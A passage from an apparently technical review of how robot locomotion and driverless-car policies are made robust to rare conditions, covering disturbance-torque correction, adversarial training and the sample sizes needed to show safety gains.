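The policy trained on the wide range scored zeros because it crouched so deeply that it walked on its knees. It stayed stable, but the researchers wanted upright walking and counted this as a failure. Crawling may be acceptable if the aim is only to avoid a catastrophe, but a policy that crawls is too cautious for a robot that has to do useful work. Dai and colleagues warn that wide ranges can have this effect. Letting the policy infer its conditions removed most of the problem, which fits the theoretical results on memory. The fitted simulator did badly on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

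The hardware trials did not include the wide-range policies, so they do not show that adaptation beats a good wide-range policy on a real robot. Adaptation also requires half an hour of data from the dangerous condition, and collecting it probably involves some falls. That is practical for a robot about to start carrying a known load, but it does not protect a robot from a patch of oil it encounters once a year.

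In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried correcting for disturbances while the robot is moving. Their program compares how the joints should respond to the motors with how they do respond, and treats the difference as a disturbance torque. It subtracts this estimate from the motor command and also gives it to the policy. The program does not need to identify whether the cause is a heavy load, a weak motor or a push.

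If $\tau_d$ is the true disturbance and $e$ is the error in the estimate, then

$$\dot e=\dot\tau_d-Le$$

where the dots denote rates of change and $L$ sets the speed of the estimator. Han and colleagues set $L$ to 1. For a constant disturbance, such as a load, the error therefore shrinks to 37% of its initial size after one second and 5% after three. A sudden push is harder. If it lasts 0.48 seconds, the estimate reaches only about 38% of the push before it ends. The robot nonetheless recovered from such a push in 72 milliseconds in simulation, compared with 204 for the baseline, and Han and colleagues credit the combination of policy and correction instead of the estimator alone.

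The method was tested on a four-legged robot weighing 11.6 kg. All policies had been trained only on flat ground, with added loads of up to 3 kg. The trials on the robot included steps down of 8 to 16 cm and five kinds of outdoor ground, from flagstones to large rocks, with five attempts at each height and on each surface.

| Real-world test | Randomized baseline | With torque correction | With correction and the estimate as an input |
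|---|---|---|---|
| Steps down completed | 4 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Outdoor crossings completed | 5 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Heaviest load carried | 7.5 kg | 11 kg | 11.5 kg |

The baseline carried 7.5 kg, two and a half times the heaviest load in its training, so a condition outside the randomization range does not always cause failure. The correction considerably increased the load the robot could carry beyond that range. But the baseline also fell in all five attempts to cross a lawn, which makes it a weak comparison. Designers can randomize the shape of the ground as well as the robot's mass, and a baseline trained that way would have been fairer.

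Estimating a disturbance has an advantage over training against it, because nobody has to list the possible causes in advance. But it works only if the robot has time to respond. The bicycle often could not recover once its front wheel hit roots that its policy had not seen.

### Adversarial training on real robots

None of these robots trained against a learned adversary. Pinto, Pan, Vinitsky and their colleagues tested their adversaries in simulation, so their results do not show how well the trained policies would work on real hardware. The closest hardware evidence comes from two related methods.

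Queeney and Benosman's risk-averse method is mathematically equivalent to letting an adversary change the physics at every step. It did well in simulated tests with moderate changes in physics. But when As and colleagues ran it on the Go1 with its standard settings, it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. The risk-averse method had trained in a single version of the simulator, and As and colleagues think the lack of randomization is the main reason it failed. Training for the worst physics close to that one version apparently could not replace training in many versions. The two approaches are compatible, though, and a combination might have done better than either.

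The other is DRAGEN, which searches for hard-to-grasp objects to use in training. This made a real robot arm more reliable than training on random shapes did. However, DRAGEN does not train a second agent, and dropping an object such as a mug is seldom catastrophic.

In a direct test, researchers would train two sets of policies for the same robot with the same amount of simulation, one with randomization alone and the other with randomization and an adversary. They would need about 2,300 trials of each kind of policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fall rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. At one trial a minute, that is 39 hours of nonstop testing for each kind. Detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500 trials of each. Researchers would also need several training runs per method.

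### The curse of rarity

The same problem is harder for cars. Human drivers in the United States have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. At 30 miles an hour and ten decisions a second, that is one crash in about 600 million decisions. Liu and Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. Nearly all driving data contain no crash, so they provide very little information for training a system to prevent crashes or for testing how often it has them. Collecting more ordinary driving data reduces the problem only slowly.

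Hidden pedestrians, failed sensors and slippery roads are difficult to record in large numbers and unsafe to stage with real traffic, according to *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026). Researchers must therefore either simulate these dangers or wait for them to occur.

By the $3/\epsilon$ rule, a fleet would need about 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that it crashes less than twice per million miles. Comparing two fleets takes much longer, because both crash rates are uncertain. If their rates per mile are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and each fleet drives $m$ miles, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires approximately

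$$m=\frac{7.85\,(1/r_1+1/r_2)}{\big(\ln(r_2/r_1)\big)^2}.$$

The table applies this formula to ordinary crashes and to a severe kind that happens once in 100 million miles.

| How much safer the second fleet is | Miles per fleet if the first has 2 crashes per million miles | Miles per fleet if the first has 1 crash per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 million | 4.9 billion |
| 20% | 177 million | 35 billion |
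| 10% | 746 million | 149 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that drives a total of 50 million miles a year would need six months to demonstrate a halving of ordinary crashes and 98 years to demonstrate a halving of severe crashes.

### Reading a driverless fleet's record

Suppose a driverless fleet of this size has 20 police-reported crashes in a year. Its rate is 0.4 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.62. The whole interval is far below the human rate of about two per million. If the fleet drives on comparable roads and counts crashes the same way, this is strong evidence that it has fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers.

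The same record provides very little information about the rate of severe crashes. A fleet that averaged one such crash per 100 million miles would have a 61% chance of having none that year. A year with none is also consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate six times as high. The fleet could be much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic and still be more dangerous than they are in some rare situation.

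The definition of a crash can change the comparison with human drivers more than any difference in training. The San Francisco estimate that counts human crashes more broadly is about 33 times the national rate of police-reported crashes. Part of the gap comes from city traffic, but much of it may come from minor collisions that nobody reports to the police. If an operator records every minor collision, its fleet will look dangerous next to police statistics. Researchers can compare only police-reported crashes for both groups, but then they have fewer events to analyze.

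A fleet that doesn't drive on icy days has no record on ice, however many miles it covers. If the operator replaces the driving policy every month, each version drives about four million miles and, at the rate in this example, has fewer than two crashes on average. A yearly total can show that the service as a whole was safe even if one of the twelve versions was dangerous.

Rare dangers may also account for only a small share of crashes, since most of those in the study that Liu and colleagues cite involved nothing unusual beforehand. A fleet can therefore lower its crash rate considerably by fixing ordinary mistakes, without making progress on the rare failures that Pan and colleagues had in mind.

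### Crediting one training method

If an operator does not disclose how it trained its cars, even a very long driving record cannot show that randomized or adversarial training made them safe. The driving policy may have learned from human driving, simulated traffic, staged failures and past crashes, in unknown proportions. Other safeguards, such as emergency brakes and remote staff, may also contribute to a driverless service's safety.

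These safeguards can hide large differences between policies. For example, one fleet's policy might make 20 potentially fatal mistakes per million miles, with an emergency system that prevents 95% of the resulting crashes. Another fleet's policy might make four, with an emergency system that prevents 75% of the crashes. Both fleets would crash once per million miles.

An operator could isolate the effect of adversarial training by randomly assigning half of its cars a policy trained with an adversary and the other half a policy trained without one. Everything else, including the routes and the emergency system, would have to be the same for both groups. In the example fleet, with 0.4 crashes per million miles, each group would have to drive about 123 million miles to detect a 50% drop in the crash rate. At 25 million miles a year per group, the experiment would last nearly five years, and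 the operator could not update either policy during that time.
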